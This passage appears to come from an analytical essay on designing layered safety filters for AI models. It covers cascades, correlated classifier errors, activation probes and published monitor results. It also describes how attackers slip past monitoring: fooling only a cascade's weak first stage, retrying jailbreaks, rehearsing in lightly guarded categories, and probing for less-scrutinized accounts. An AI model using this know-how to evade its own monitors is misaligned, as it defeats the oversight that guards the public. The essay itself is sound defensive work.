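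*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images. In that method, a first layer that used little computation rejected most candidates and left the heavier computation for the doubtful ones. Unlike a safety filter, it did not face adversaries who designed inputs to fool the first layer.

### Attackers need to fool only one stage of a cascade

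An attacker has to fool every layer of a system that blocks on any alarm, but only the easier stage of a cascade. The easier stage is often the first, which uses the weaker model, and whatever it passes never reaches the second.

Suppose an attacker finds a wording that stage one misses 60% of the time instead of 5%, while stage two still detects 90%. The cascade's detection rate falls to 36%, and even a perfect stage two would raise it only to 40%. The same stages in a block-on-any system would still detect 94%.

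In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built cascades that used less than a tenth of the compute of a large classifier, with little loss of accuracy on stored test prompts. But nobody had attacked those cascades directly, and the researchers warned that even a slightly worse first stage could give attackers a significant advantage if it was easier to fool.

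*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defence built for two small models. The first design applied its protections only to prompts that a classifier flagged. In a test on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, the classifier cleared 116 as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The requests came from a fixed list, so nobody had written them to fool this classifier.

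On one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against this design. When the researchers applied just one of its two protections to every prompt, only 20.3% succeeded, and they abandoned the classifier.

An operator who wants to keep a cascade can reduce the risk by lowering stage one's threshold, or by running several lightweight detectors and escalating when any of them fires. It can also send a random share of unflagged exchanges to stage two.

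### How correlated errors change the totals

Filters often miss the same things, so their errors are rarely independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input. If the layers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

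Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the second layer catches 45% of the attacks that the first layer misses, rather than 90%.

In a cascade, the same correlation helps. If the 90% in the running example is stage two's detection rate over all harmful exchanges, including those it never receives, a correlation of 0.5 raises the cascade's detection rate from 85.5% to about 88.8%.

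Positive correlation between the stages' errors helps a cascade and hurts a block-on-any system because a cascade misses every exchange that either stage misses, while a block-on-any system misses only those that both miss. Correlation therefore changes the two detection rates by equal amounts in opposite directions. Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, stage one misses 50 and stage two would miss 100. If the errors are independent, both stages miss the same 5 exchanges, so the cascade misses 145 and the block-on-any system misses 5. At a correlation of 0.5, the overlap grows to about 38, so the cascade misses about 112 and the block-on-any system about 38.

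The effects are reversed for false alarms. A cascade blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it, so it blocks more of them when the stages' false alarms coincide. In the running example, a correlation of 0.2 between false alarms would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.48%, or from about 500 wrongly blocked exchanges a day to about 4,800. A block-on-any system wrongly blocks fewer users when false alarms coincide.

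The best second stage for a cascade therefore flags the same harmful exchanges as the first stage but different harmless ones. This can make the cascade slightly more accurate than its second stage alone, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes found. They think the first stage cleared many harmless exchanges that the second would have flagged, and few harmful ones.

This doesn't justify building two stages that fail in the same way. Correlated misses can raise a cascade's detection rate only as far as that of its weaker stage, which is 90% in the example. An attacker who has found a way past one of two similar stages can probably get past both.

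### Correlations measured in practice

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, such as deleting a database. A safe system would block 560 of them. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in about 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors.

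A set of 174 text-matching rules did worse alone, missing 13.4%. Combined with one of the judges, it missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected if their misses were independent. Although the rules were weaker, they were a better addition than a second judge because they worked differently. By Yang's measure, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules and a judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1.

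Improving one layer can also fail to improve the whole system. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a subject area they were not written for.

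Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an adaptive attacker separately against each of seven safeguards around a small open-weight model and compared which harmful requests got through. When they left out one strong classifier that blocked nearly everything, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

Most of the correlation in those figures arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, rather than because the safeguards share weaknesses. When the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for this difference between requests removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards, and building layers on different principles cannot remove that part.

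The attacker also used a different prompt against each safeguard, so the correlations show which requests are vulnerable. They don't measure how often a single message gets past two layers, which the formula requires.

An operator cannot safely infer a whole system's performance from tests of its parts. When the researchers attacked the assembled system, more attacks succeeded than the single-layer results had predicted, wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell. The system also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Five of the seven safeguards had adjustable thresholds or fixed rules for blocking, and those with thresholds each blocked only 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions.

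### Anthropic's change from two layers to a cascade

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, is the best-documented example of a company moving from blocking on any alarm to escalating to a stronger check. In the paper, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Arrangement | Compute, relative to the oldest | Share of real traffic refused |
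|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Activation probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the oldest system, one classifier checked the prompt, another checked the answer, and either could block. Each had access to only half of the exchange, and some attacks looked harmless when the halves were checked separately. Adding layers does not help against an attack if no layer has enough information to recognize it.

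The exchange classifier fixed this by checking the prompt and then the answer as the model wrote it, using the prompt as context. It used 50% more compute because Anthropic chose a larger model to check the answers.

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about one-third as much compute as the larger second one. The researchers set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the formula gives an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the figure the researchers report.

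The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for about a threefold reduction, so the cascade and the remaining changes contributed a little less than a factor of two.

Stage one used 77% of the compute, so even a second stage that used none would have saved less than a quarter of the total. The production system therefore replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives an average compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure. The researchers report the same eightfold reduction. The system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

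In a month-long trial, the production system refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Its overall refusal rate was slightly higher than the two-stage cascade's. In tests by invited attackers, it had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of the four systems.

After the probe escalates an exchange, its score still counts toward the final decision, so the system is not a pure cascade. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the external classifier's. Suppose the system blocks anything above zero, the probe gives a score of 3, and the classifier gives −2. The weighted score is 0.75, so the system blocks the exchange. A pure cascade would have let it through, because only the classifier's score would have counted.

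Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores works best when the two make different errors, because a confident correct score can then outweigh a mistaken one. But the classifier still never examines what the probe passes, so the production system keeps the main weakness of a cascade.

### How the probe learns and why its errors differ

Anthropic's probe is linear: it multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. It reads every layer of the model and produces a new score at each token, a word or piece of a word. For the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

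Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not set off an alarm. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

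The other change concerns how much each position counts in training. If *z*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*, the weight on the error there is

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*/τ),

where the sum runs over all positions and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a harmful exchange, positions that the probe considers harmless have almost no weight, so it can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident alarm has a large weight and so a large penalty. This suits a filter that works during the answer, because a single alarm is enough to cut the answer off. Each change improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

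The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to break earlier systems. With thresholds set so that both refused ordinary conversations at the same rate, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

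The likely reason is that the external classifier and the probe use different information. The classifier is a separate model that reads the text itself, while the probe uses what the guarded model has already computed. A disguised request might mislead the classifier, but the guarded model has to work out what the request means to give a useful answer. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output.

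Alotaibi and Ahmed's results cast some doubt on that argument. Their probe, which read a single middle layer, blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts. It blocked none of the 100 prompts their attack optimized against it, though it blocked 49% on a second model with stronger safety training. Their attacker could test every candidate prompt against the probe, which outsiders normally cannot do. Unlike theirs, Anthropic's probe reads all layers. A probe's resistance to attack probably depends a good deal on how much attackers can learn about its scores.

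Developers are also moving beyond linear probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that reads every layer at every token and adds a small neural network that can take earlier tokens into account.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The first stage of OpenAI's monitor has an easier task than the first stage of Anthropic's cascade, because it judges only the topic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this topic classifier recognized 96.0% of biology content in tests. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning monitor detected 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous.

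According to the card, an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and "all layers of system protection". An attacker does have to get past both the refusals and the monitor, but can get past the monitor by evading only its first tier, because content that the topic filter fails to recognize as biology never reaches the reasoning model.

Screening by topic first still has an advantage, because an attacker can often make a harmful biology question look innocent but will find it harder to make the exchange look unrelated to biology and still get a usable answer. However, the filter also escalates honest biology questions. Almost every exchange a working biologist has goes to the reasoning monitor, so the first tier does little to protect them from the monitor's false alarms.

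For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI added topic classifiers that read the model's activations. Content now goes to the second tier if any topic classifier flags it. This block-on-any logic makes sense in the first stage of a cascade, because a false alarm there only uses some extra compute, while missed content never reaches the second tier. OpenAI kept the same safeguards for two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

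OpenAI's results for the whole GPT-5.6 monitor also allow a rough estimate of correlation.

| Share of dangerous test cases detected | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| From the answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Overall, if errors were independent | 98.7% | 94.9% |

The last row is a calculation. The overall rates are higher than the rates for prompts or answers alone, so a case presumably counts as detected if the monitor flags either part. If so, and if all the figures come from the same cases, the correlation between missing the prompt and missing the answer is about 0.4 in biology and 0.8 in cybersecurity. Checking the prompt as well as the answer raises the detection rate by about five percentage points in biology but less than one in cybersecurity.

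The model may also fail to refuse some of the same attacks that the monitor misses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, leaving 41% that it didn't refuse. The monitor missed 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases in a different test. If these errors were independent, about 8% of attacks would get past both layers. If they overlapped completely, 19.4% would get through, and the refusals would add nothing to the monitor. This range is only a rough guide because the two rates come from different tests. OpenAI would need to run both layers on the same attacks to find the real figure.

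### Two layers against an attacker with ten attempts

After abandoning their gated design, Bayoumi and colleagues applied two layers to every request. The first adds instructions that tell the model to treat the user's text as data and remind it of its safety obligations. After the model answers, the second layer has the same model reread the answer without the rest of the conversation, and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

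They tested this design on the 300 HarmBench requests, first with fixed prompts and then with an attacking language model that could revise its prompt up to ten times.

| Share of harmful requests that succeeded | Fixed prompts | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both layers | 4.0% | 11.7% |

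The layers help on both models, but much less than the results with fixed prompts suggest. If each attempt on Qwen had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The corresponding figure for Llama is about 34%. The actual rates are lower, probably because some requests are much harder than others and the attacker keeps failing on the same ones.

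Most of the benefit came from checking the answer. With fixed prompts on Qwen, attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time against one type of added instruction, and adding a second type lowered the rate only to 18.3%. Adding the answer check lowered it to 9.7%. Both types of instruction rely on the model obeying them while it reads the attacker's text, so they tend to fail together. With ten attempts, 73% of the requests that succeeded against one type also succeeded against the other. The answer check depends instead on the model recognizing its own harmful output. The defence held up much better on Llama than on Qwen, and the researchers warn operators to test such a defence on the model they plan to use.

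False refusals also increased, as the block-on-any formula predicts. On harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, they rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer. The answer check caused 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, and the added instructions caused the rest. An operator might do better to keep the answer check and drop some of the instructions, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that combination.

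## Dividing the detection budget across stages and attack routes

Once the stages are in place, the operator has to decide how to divide the detection budget among them. This budget may be compute, reviewers' hours, or the number of harmless users the operator is willing to block. If attackers won't adapt to the division, the operator should try to detect as many attacks as possible overall. But if they will, the operator should strengthen the weakest point, even if few attacks have targeted it so far.

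### Spending against a fixed threat

If attacks arrive in a fixed pattern, the operator should put each unit of budget where it adds the most detection, until another unit would add the same amount at every stage. This works as long as each additional unit spent on a stage adds less detection than the one before.

The hypothetical cascade described earlier detects 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of harmful exchanges. One more percentage point of detection at stage one adds 0.90 points to the total, because stage two misses a tenth of what it receives. One more point at stage two adds 0.95 points. Improving stage two is therefore slightly better, ignoring how much of the budget each improvement uses.

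Differences in resource use can easily reverse this. If the operator lowered stage one's threshold so that it flagged 96% of harmful exchanges but also 6% of harmless ones, another 1% of traffic would go to stage two at 100 units per check. That would add an average of 1 unit per exchange and raise overall detection by 0.90 percentage points. A larger stage-two model might detect 91% and use 120 units per check. Because it would run on only 5% of traffic, it would also add 1 unit per exchange, and it would raise overall detection by 0.95 points. But if the larger model used 150 units per check, it would add 2.5 units per exchange, and lowering the threshold would be the better choice. The lower threshold would, however, block about 600 harmless exchanges a day instead of 500.

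Loosening stage one adds cost almost entirely at stage two, so an operator that budgets for each stage separately can easily choose badly. For ports, *An integrated model for screening cargo containers* (2013) sets the primary and secondary screening policies together under a single budget.

In a block-on-any system, the same improvements are worth much less. One more percentage point of detection at stage one raises the total from 99.5% to 99.6%, while one more at stage two raises it to only 99.55%. Improving one stage helps only against attacks that the other stage misses. Because the weaker stage misses more attacks, an extra point is worth more at the stronger stage.

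Public budgets often follow cruder rules. After September 11, 2001, the US Congress set up a fund to help states protect against terrorism. More than a third of the money was split equally among the states and the rest by population, regardless of what each state had to protect. *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) proposed equalizing the marginal expected loss across all targets instead, which is the rule above applied to targets rather than stages.

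### When attackers choose the route

An attack route might be a subject area, a language, or a feature such as file upload. Suppose a system has two routes and the operator has 3 units of detection budget to divide between them. With *x* units assigned to route one, the filters miss a fraction exp(−*x*) of the attacks there. Route two is easier to defend, and *x* units reduce its miss rate to exp(−2*x*). So far, 90% of attacks have used route two.

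| How the operator divides 3 units | Route one | Route two | Average miss rate on past traffic | Miss rate on the weaker route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past attacks | 0.30 | 2.70 | 7.8% | 74.1% |
| Best for past attacks | 1.04 | 1.96 | 5.3% | 35.5% |
| Equal miss rates | 2.00 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 13.5% |

The second row follows the rule for a fixed threat, which is optimal as long as attackers keep using the two routes in the same proportions. Once they notice that route one is weaker and switch to it, the miss rate rises from 5.3% to 35.5%. Equalizing the two miss rates puts most of the budget on the route that hardly anyone has used, but attackers then gain nothing by switching. This is called a minimax allocation because it minimizes the maximum miss rate an attacker can find.

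*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves a version of this problem in which each unit spent at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance events is to concentrate spending on the sites where it has the most impact, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread spending to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Proportional allocation, the common practice, matches neither policy and is also the worst choice in the table if attackers can move.

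Equalizing protects against attackers who switch routes, but if none do, it lets through 13.5% of attacks instead of 5.3%. The two allocations let through the same share of attacks when about 35% of attacks use route one, so an operator that expects more than that should equalize.

Some attackers will probably adapt while others keep using a method they know. If half keep to the old pattern and half adapt by picking the weaker route, the best division is about 1.84 and 1.16 units, which is close to equalizing. If at least 63% adapt, equalizing is optimal. An operator can therefore divide the budget as if every attacker adapts, even if some probably won't.

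Adding a route raises the miss rate unless the budget grows. If the company launches a feature that is as hard to defend as route one and keeps the budget at 3 units, the best it can do is a miss rate of about 30% on all three routes. Getting back to 13.5% takes another 2 units. Jailbreaks take much more effort in some domains than in others, so splitting the budget equally will rarely produce equal protection.

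The equalizing allocation is also the best response to a fixed threat in which two-thirds of attacks use route one, the least favourable mix for the operator. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for games in which a defender spreads limited resources over many targets. A fast method for finding the best defence against any given mix of attacks can be turned into one for finding the best defence against a strategic attacker, and vice versa.

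### Routes that differ in harm

A successful attack on one route may do far more harm than on another. If attackers want to do as much harm as possible, the operator should equalize the miss rate multiplied by the harm. Xu writes the problem as a linear program, meaning that the goal and all the limits are weighted sums, which computers can solve quickly even when there are many of them. With *dᵢ* for the detection rate on route *i*, and *rᵢ* and *cᵢ* for the defender's payoffs when it detects or misses an attack there, the defender makes *u* as large as possible subject to

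*dᵢrᵢ* + (1 − *dᵢ*)*cᵢ* ≥ *u* for every route *i*.

Here *u* is the defender's payoff on whichever route is worst for it.

In the two-route example, suppose a successful attack does 1 unit of harm on route one and 5 on route two. The best division gives about 1.46 units of the budget to route one and 1.54 to route two. The filters then miss 23.1% of attacks on route one and 4.6% on route two, and an attempt on either does 0.23 units of harm on average. If the operator had kept the miss rates equal, an attempt on route two would have done 0.68 units on average. If a successful attack on route two were more than about 400 times as harmful as one on route one, the operator should spend nothing on route one, because an attempt there would do less harm on average than an attempt on route two, even with the whole budget spent on route two.

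Attackers may not care about harm in the way the operator does. Someone who wants to show off a jailbreak may value both routes equally and try the easier one. The operator could then divide the budget almost exactly 2 to 1, leaving route one slightly weaker. These attackers would all choose route one, and an attempt would do about 0.14 units of harm instead of 0.23. But if the operator has misjudged them and they do want to cause harm, they will choose route two, and an attempt will do 0.68 units of harm. I would not use this kind of decoy to protect against biological weapons.

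Computing how to steer attackers is also hard. Schlenker, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Get Me to My GATE On Time*, proved this for airport screening by comparing it to packing a sack of limited capacity with the most valuable items. In their construction, each type of attacker can choose between two flights, and the screener wants them all to choose the less harmful one. To divert one type, the screener must check every passenger in the corresponding group on the more harmful flight, which uses up screening capacity. Choosing which types to divert is then the same problem as choosing which items to pack, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

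### Threat screening games

Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, combined routes, stages and limited capacity in one model, which they call a threat screening game. They built it with the US Transportation Security Administration, which screened about 800 million airline passengers a year. The agency was planning to base each passenger's screening on both their risk level and their flight.

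The screener divides passengers into categories, such as high-risk passengers on a particular flight. Each kind of screening equipment can check only a limited number of people an hour. A "team" is a combination of equipment, such as an X-ray machine and a metal detector, used to screen one passenger. Each team has a known chance of detecting each attack method. The screener must screen everyone and decides what share of each category to send to each team.

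The attacker sees these shares but not which team a given passenger will get. They choose an hour, a flight and an attack method, but the agency assigns their risk level. The screener doesn't know the attacker's risk level, so it uses estimated probabilities to look for the shares that minimize the expected harm from the attacker's best choice.

Each of these elements has a counterpart in an AI service.

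| Airport | AI filter |
|---|---|
| Risk level of a passenger | Risk level of an account |
| Flight | Subject area or product feature |
| Piece of equipment | Stage, such as a classifier or a human reviewer |
| Team | Set of stages that checks one exchange |
| Passengers per hour | Compute or reviewers' time available per hour |
| Attack method | Type of jailbreak |
| Team's chance of detection | Detection rate of those stages together against that type |
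| Ordinary passengers | Harmless exchanges, which use most of the capacity |

In an invented example, a service has equal amounts of biology and cybersecurity traffic, and a successful attack in biology does twice as much harm as one in cybersecurity. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a reasoning monitor can check up to half of them. Attackers know two types of jailbreak.

| Stages that check the exchange | Detection of type A | Detection of type B |
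|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 60% | 30% |
| Classifier and monitor | 90% | 80% |

Attackers will use type B, because it works better against both sets of stages, so better detection of type A would not help. The best plan sends a random 80% of biology exchanges and 20% of cybersecurity exchanges to the monitor. The filters then miss 30% of type B attacks in biology and 60% in cybersecurity, which gives a harm-weighted miss rate of 0.6 in each. Dividing the monitor evenly would raise the biology rate to 0.9. Using it only for biology would lower that rate to 0.4 but raise the cybersecurity rate to 0.7.

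If traffic doubles in the busiest hour but the monitor's capacity stays the same, the monitor can check only a quarter of exchanges. The best plan is then to use it only on biology exchanges, checking half of them, and the expected harm rises to 0.9. An attacker who can choose when to attack will choose that hour, so the operator needs enough capacity for the peak rather than for the average.

The airport model needs two changes before an AI company could use it. The first is a limit on the share of harmless exchanges the company blocks, because the model penalizes false alarms only through the capacity that harmless passengers use up. This limit is easy to add because the share is another weighted sum.

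The airport also picks a team before it screens the passenger, while in a cascade the decision to escalate depends on stage one's score. The operator could get around this by treating a whole cascade, including its thresholds, as one team. Solving the game would then mean choosing between a strict cascade and a looser one for each kind of traffic. The operator would have to measure each cascade's detection rate as a whole.

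The operator can also use the model to decide whether to buy more capacity, improve a stage, or divide its existing capacity differently. Improving the check that everyone gets can help more than improving how people are selected for a second check.

### Computing the plan

To plan one hour of screening, Brown and colleagues compute the average number of passengers from each category that should go to each team, rather than a probability for every way of assigning individual passengers to teams. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a realistic airport has about 10³³ such assignments. Computing the averages takes only a small linear program, but they may be impossible to carry out.

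For example, suppose there are three checks, A, B and C, that can each handle one exchange an hour, and the possible teams are A and B, B and C, and A and C. The checks' individual capacities would allow each team to screen half an exchange an hour, for a total of one and a half. But whenever one team screens an exchange, only one check is left, which is too few for another team. The service can therefore never screen more than one exchange an hour, so no random schedule can average one and a half.

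Finding the largest set of teams that don't share a check is a well-known hard problem when there are many checks and teams. Sinha and colleagues use this difficulty to prove that threat screening games are hard to solve even approximately. Brown and colleagues had already proved that solving them exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

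To get around this, the algorithm starts from the averages. Where two checks share a team, it divides one check's capacity into two whole-number parts, one for the shared teams and one for the rest. When possible, it chooses divisions that still allow those averages. Once it has separated all the overlaps, every remaining set of averages corresponds to a real random schedule, and the screener can draw an assignment from that schedule.

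Brown and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated games with five risk levels, five kinds of equipment, ten teams and three attack methods. The attacker gained between 1 and 10 from an undetected attack and lost nothing if caught. The assumption that a caught attacker loses nothing fits a chatbot better than an airport. The algorithm's plans matched the theoretical upper limit in every reported case, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the leading exact method.

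They also compared screening by risk level and flight with two simpler schemes, one that screened by risk level alone and one that treated everyone alike. The full scheme always did best, though it could not have done worse than the others, because more freedom never makes the best plan worse. In an example with five flights, the simpler schemes protected one flight adequately but left another exposed. The attackers were simulated and had perfect information, so the experiments don't show how real attackers would respond.

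With six risk levels and twenty teams, the algorithm could still handle only 110 flights within an hour of computing, while Atlanta's airport could have 220 departures an hour. Sinha and colleagues wrote a faster method that rounds the averages to whole numbers, then adjusts the result to meet any limits the rounding broke. It solved games with 280 flights in under 25 seconds. Where they could compare the two methods, the faster one lost at most about 1.5% of the value on average.

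For most AI filters, the rounding problem hardly matters. If each of the three checks could handle 1,000 exchanges an hour, the service could give 500 to each team and screen exactly 1,500. Rounding matters only when a resource handles very few cases, such as a specialist who can read ten conversations a day. The difficulty that Schlenker and colleagues found is more serious for AI companies because it comes from attackers who want different things, and it remains even when traffic is high.

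### Choosing and ordering tests at a port

A threat screening game takes the possible teams as given. Research on shipping containers covers how to build a team by choosing its tests, their order, and their thresholds.

Boros and colleagues describe a 2003 study by P. D. Stroud and K. J. Saeger of a port that had to catch 81.5% of bad containers as cheaply as possible, using four hypothetical sensors. A sensor's discriminating power is the distance between its average readings for good and bad containers, measured in standard deviations.

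| Test | Cost per use | Discriminating power | Share of containers tested in the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | $0.32 | 4.37, for only half of bad containers | 100% |
| Sensor 2 | $0.92 | 1.53 | 100% |
| Sensor 3 | $57 | 2.9 | 14% |
| Sensor 4 | $176 | 4.6 | 2% |
| Opening by hand | $600 | Finds everything | Under 0.1% |

The last entry is calculated from the published thresholds. The best design cost $13.56 per container. Other designs used the same rule for which combinations of readings trigger a manual inspection, but ran the tests in a different order. The worst of them started with sensor 3 or 4 and cost more than $148.

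A two-stage AI cascade is similar. If the stages err independently, reversing their order leaves the detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, because each is a product of the two stages' rates. But in the running example, reversing them would raise the cost from about 6 units per exchange to about 100. The stage with the lower cost per exchange cleared should go first. That cost is *c*/(1 − *f*), where *c* is the stage's cost per exchange and *f* is the share of traffic it flags. In the example, it is about 1 for stage one and 101 for stage two.

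With more stages, trial and error soon fails. Boros, Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal sequential inspection policies*, repeat a formula for the number of possible designs when each test gives one of two results. With *N* tests it is

*T*(*N*) = 2 + *N* × *T*(*N* − 1)², where *T*(0) = 2.

Two tests allow 74 designs, three allow 16,430, and four allow more than a billion. The method builds up from small sets of tests instead of listing every design. It finds the best policies for each set, puts a new test in front of them, and discards any policy that another one, or a random mixture of others, beats on cost and detection. This gives a curve of the highest detection rate for every budget.

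Such a curve would suit AI companies because they can draw it without first estimating the cost of a missed attack. The 2006 paper warns that people can adjust that estimate until the current budget looks "adequate". However, the method assumes that the tests are independent, and the stages of AI filters usually are not.

In both papers, a sensor can also sort containers into more than two groups. With one threshold per sensor, set at the reading that good and bad containers produce equally often, the cheapest plan in the 2006 paper cost $16.75. With seven thresholds per sensor, it cost $12.07 for the same detection rate. About two-thirds of that saving only makes up for the badly placed single threshold, since Stroud and Saeger had reached $13.56 by tuning theirs. The 2010 method reduced the cost to $11.87. For an AI cascade, this suggests that a later stage should use the first stage's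 score, not just its decision to flag the exchange. Anthropic's production system does this by averaging the scores of its probe and classifier.

When the budget is very small, it can be best to leave some containers unchecked. In one example in the 2006 paper, a sensor reading costs 1 and opening a container costs 5. With a budget of 1.1 per container, a port that scans everything can open only 2% of containers and catches about 31% of the bad ones. If it released a random 23% unchecked, it could open more of the rest and would catch about 37%. (The percentages are calculated from the paper's distributions.) But an attacker who can keep retrying would soon get an attempt through unchecked, so skipping checks at random would be dangerous for a chatbot.

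### What the models omit when attackers learn

The container models maximize average detection over a fixed population of bad containers, and the average can hide a serious weakness. In Stroud and Saeger's example, sensor 1 recognizes only half of the bad containers. Their published thresholds imply that the best design catches about 98% of the bad containers sensor 1 can recognize but only 65% of the rest. A smuggler who learned which kind of cargo sensor 1 cannot recognize would raise the chance of getting through from 18.5% to about 35%.

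Boros and colleagues argue that choosing at random between several designs makes it harder for smugglers to adapt their packaging. This helps if packaging that fools one design doesn't fool another. It helps much less if all the designs depend on the same sensor. An AI company would have this problem if all its cascades started with the same probe.

Threat screening games include an attacker who picks the weakest point, but only from a fixed list of methods with known detection rates. A new type of jailbreak adds to that list, and the old plan may no longer be the best one. If attackers in the two-route example find a way to make route two as hard to defend as route one, the miss rate on route two rises from 13.5% to 36.8% while the budget is still divided 2 to 1. Once the operator notices the change, it can reduce that rate to 22.3% by dividing the budget evenly.

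The attacker in these games also knows the whole plan from the start and attacks once in each period. A real attacker begins with less information and has many more attempts. Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the two routes alternates between them, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 90% against the budget that is best for past attacks and 77% against the equalized budget. Equalizing still helps, but neither system is secure, and an attacker facing the unequal budget also learns which route is easier.

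An attacker could develop a jailbreak in a lightly guarded, low-harm category, where failures have few consequences, and then try it in a dangerous one. The models also don't account for this, because they treat the detection rate in each category as separate, which makes it seem reasonable to guard low-harm categories lightly. If the same classifier guards both categories, what the attacker learned in the first may well work in the second. An operator that expects this should spend more on the low-harm routes than the equalizing rule implies, or guard the dangerous ones with stages that attackers cannot practise against elsewhere.

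## Giving some users more scrutiny than others

An operator can also divide its detection budget unevenly, checking some accounts more closely than others. Airports call this risk-based screening. The Congressional Research Service explains that US airport security searches passengers on a "selectee" list more thoroughly and moves low-risk passengers through faster lanes under a scheme called Pre-Check. AI companies likewise apply stricter safeguards to accounts that look suspicious and looser ones to customers they have vetted.

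Most users are harmless, so concentrating scrutiny on a suspicious few should catch more attackers for the same effort. But people can often discover which group they are in, and an attacker with a choice of accounts will use one that gets less scrutiny.

### Carnival Booth

Chakrabarti and Strauss described a probing attack on airline passenger profiling, which they named Carnival Booth after the stall where anyone can step up and see if they win. A group keeps sending its members on trial flights until one of them has passed several times without a search, then uses that person for the attack.

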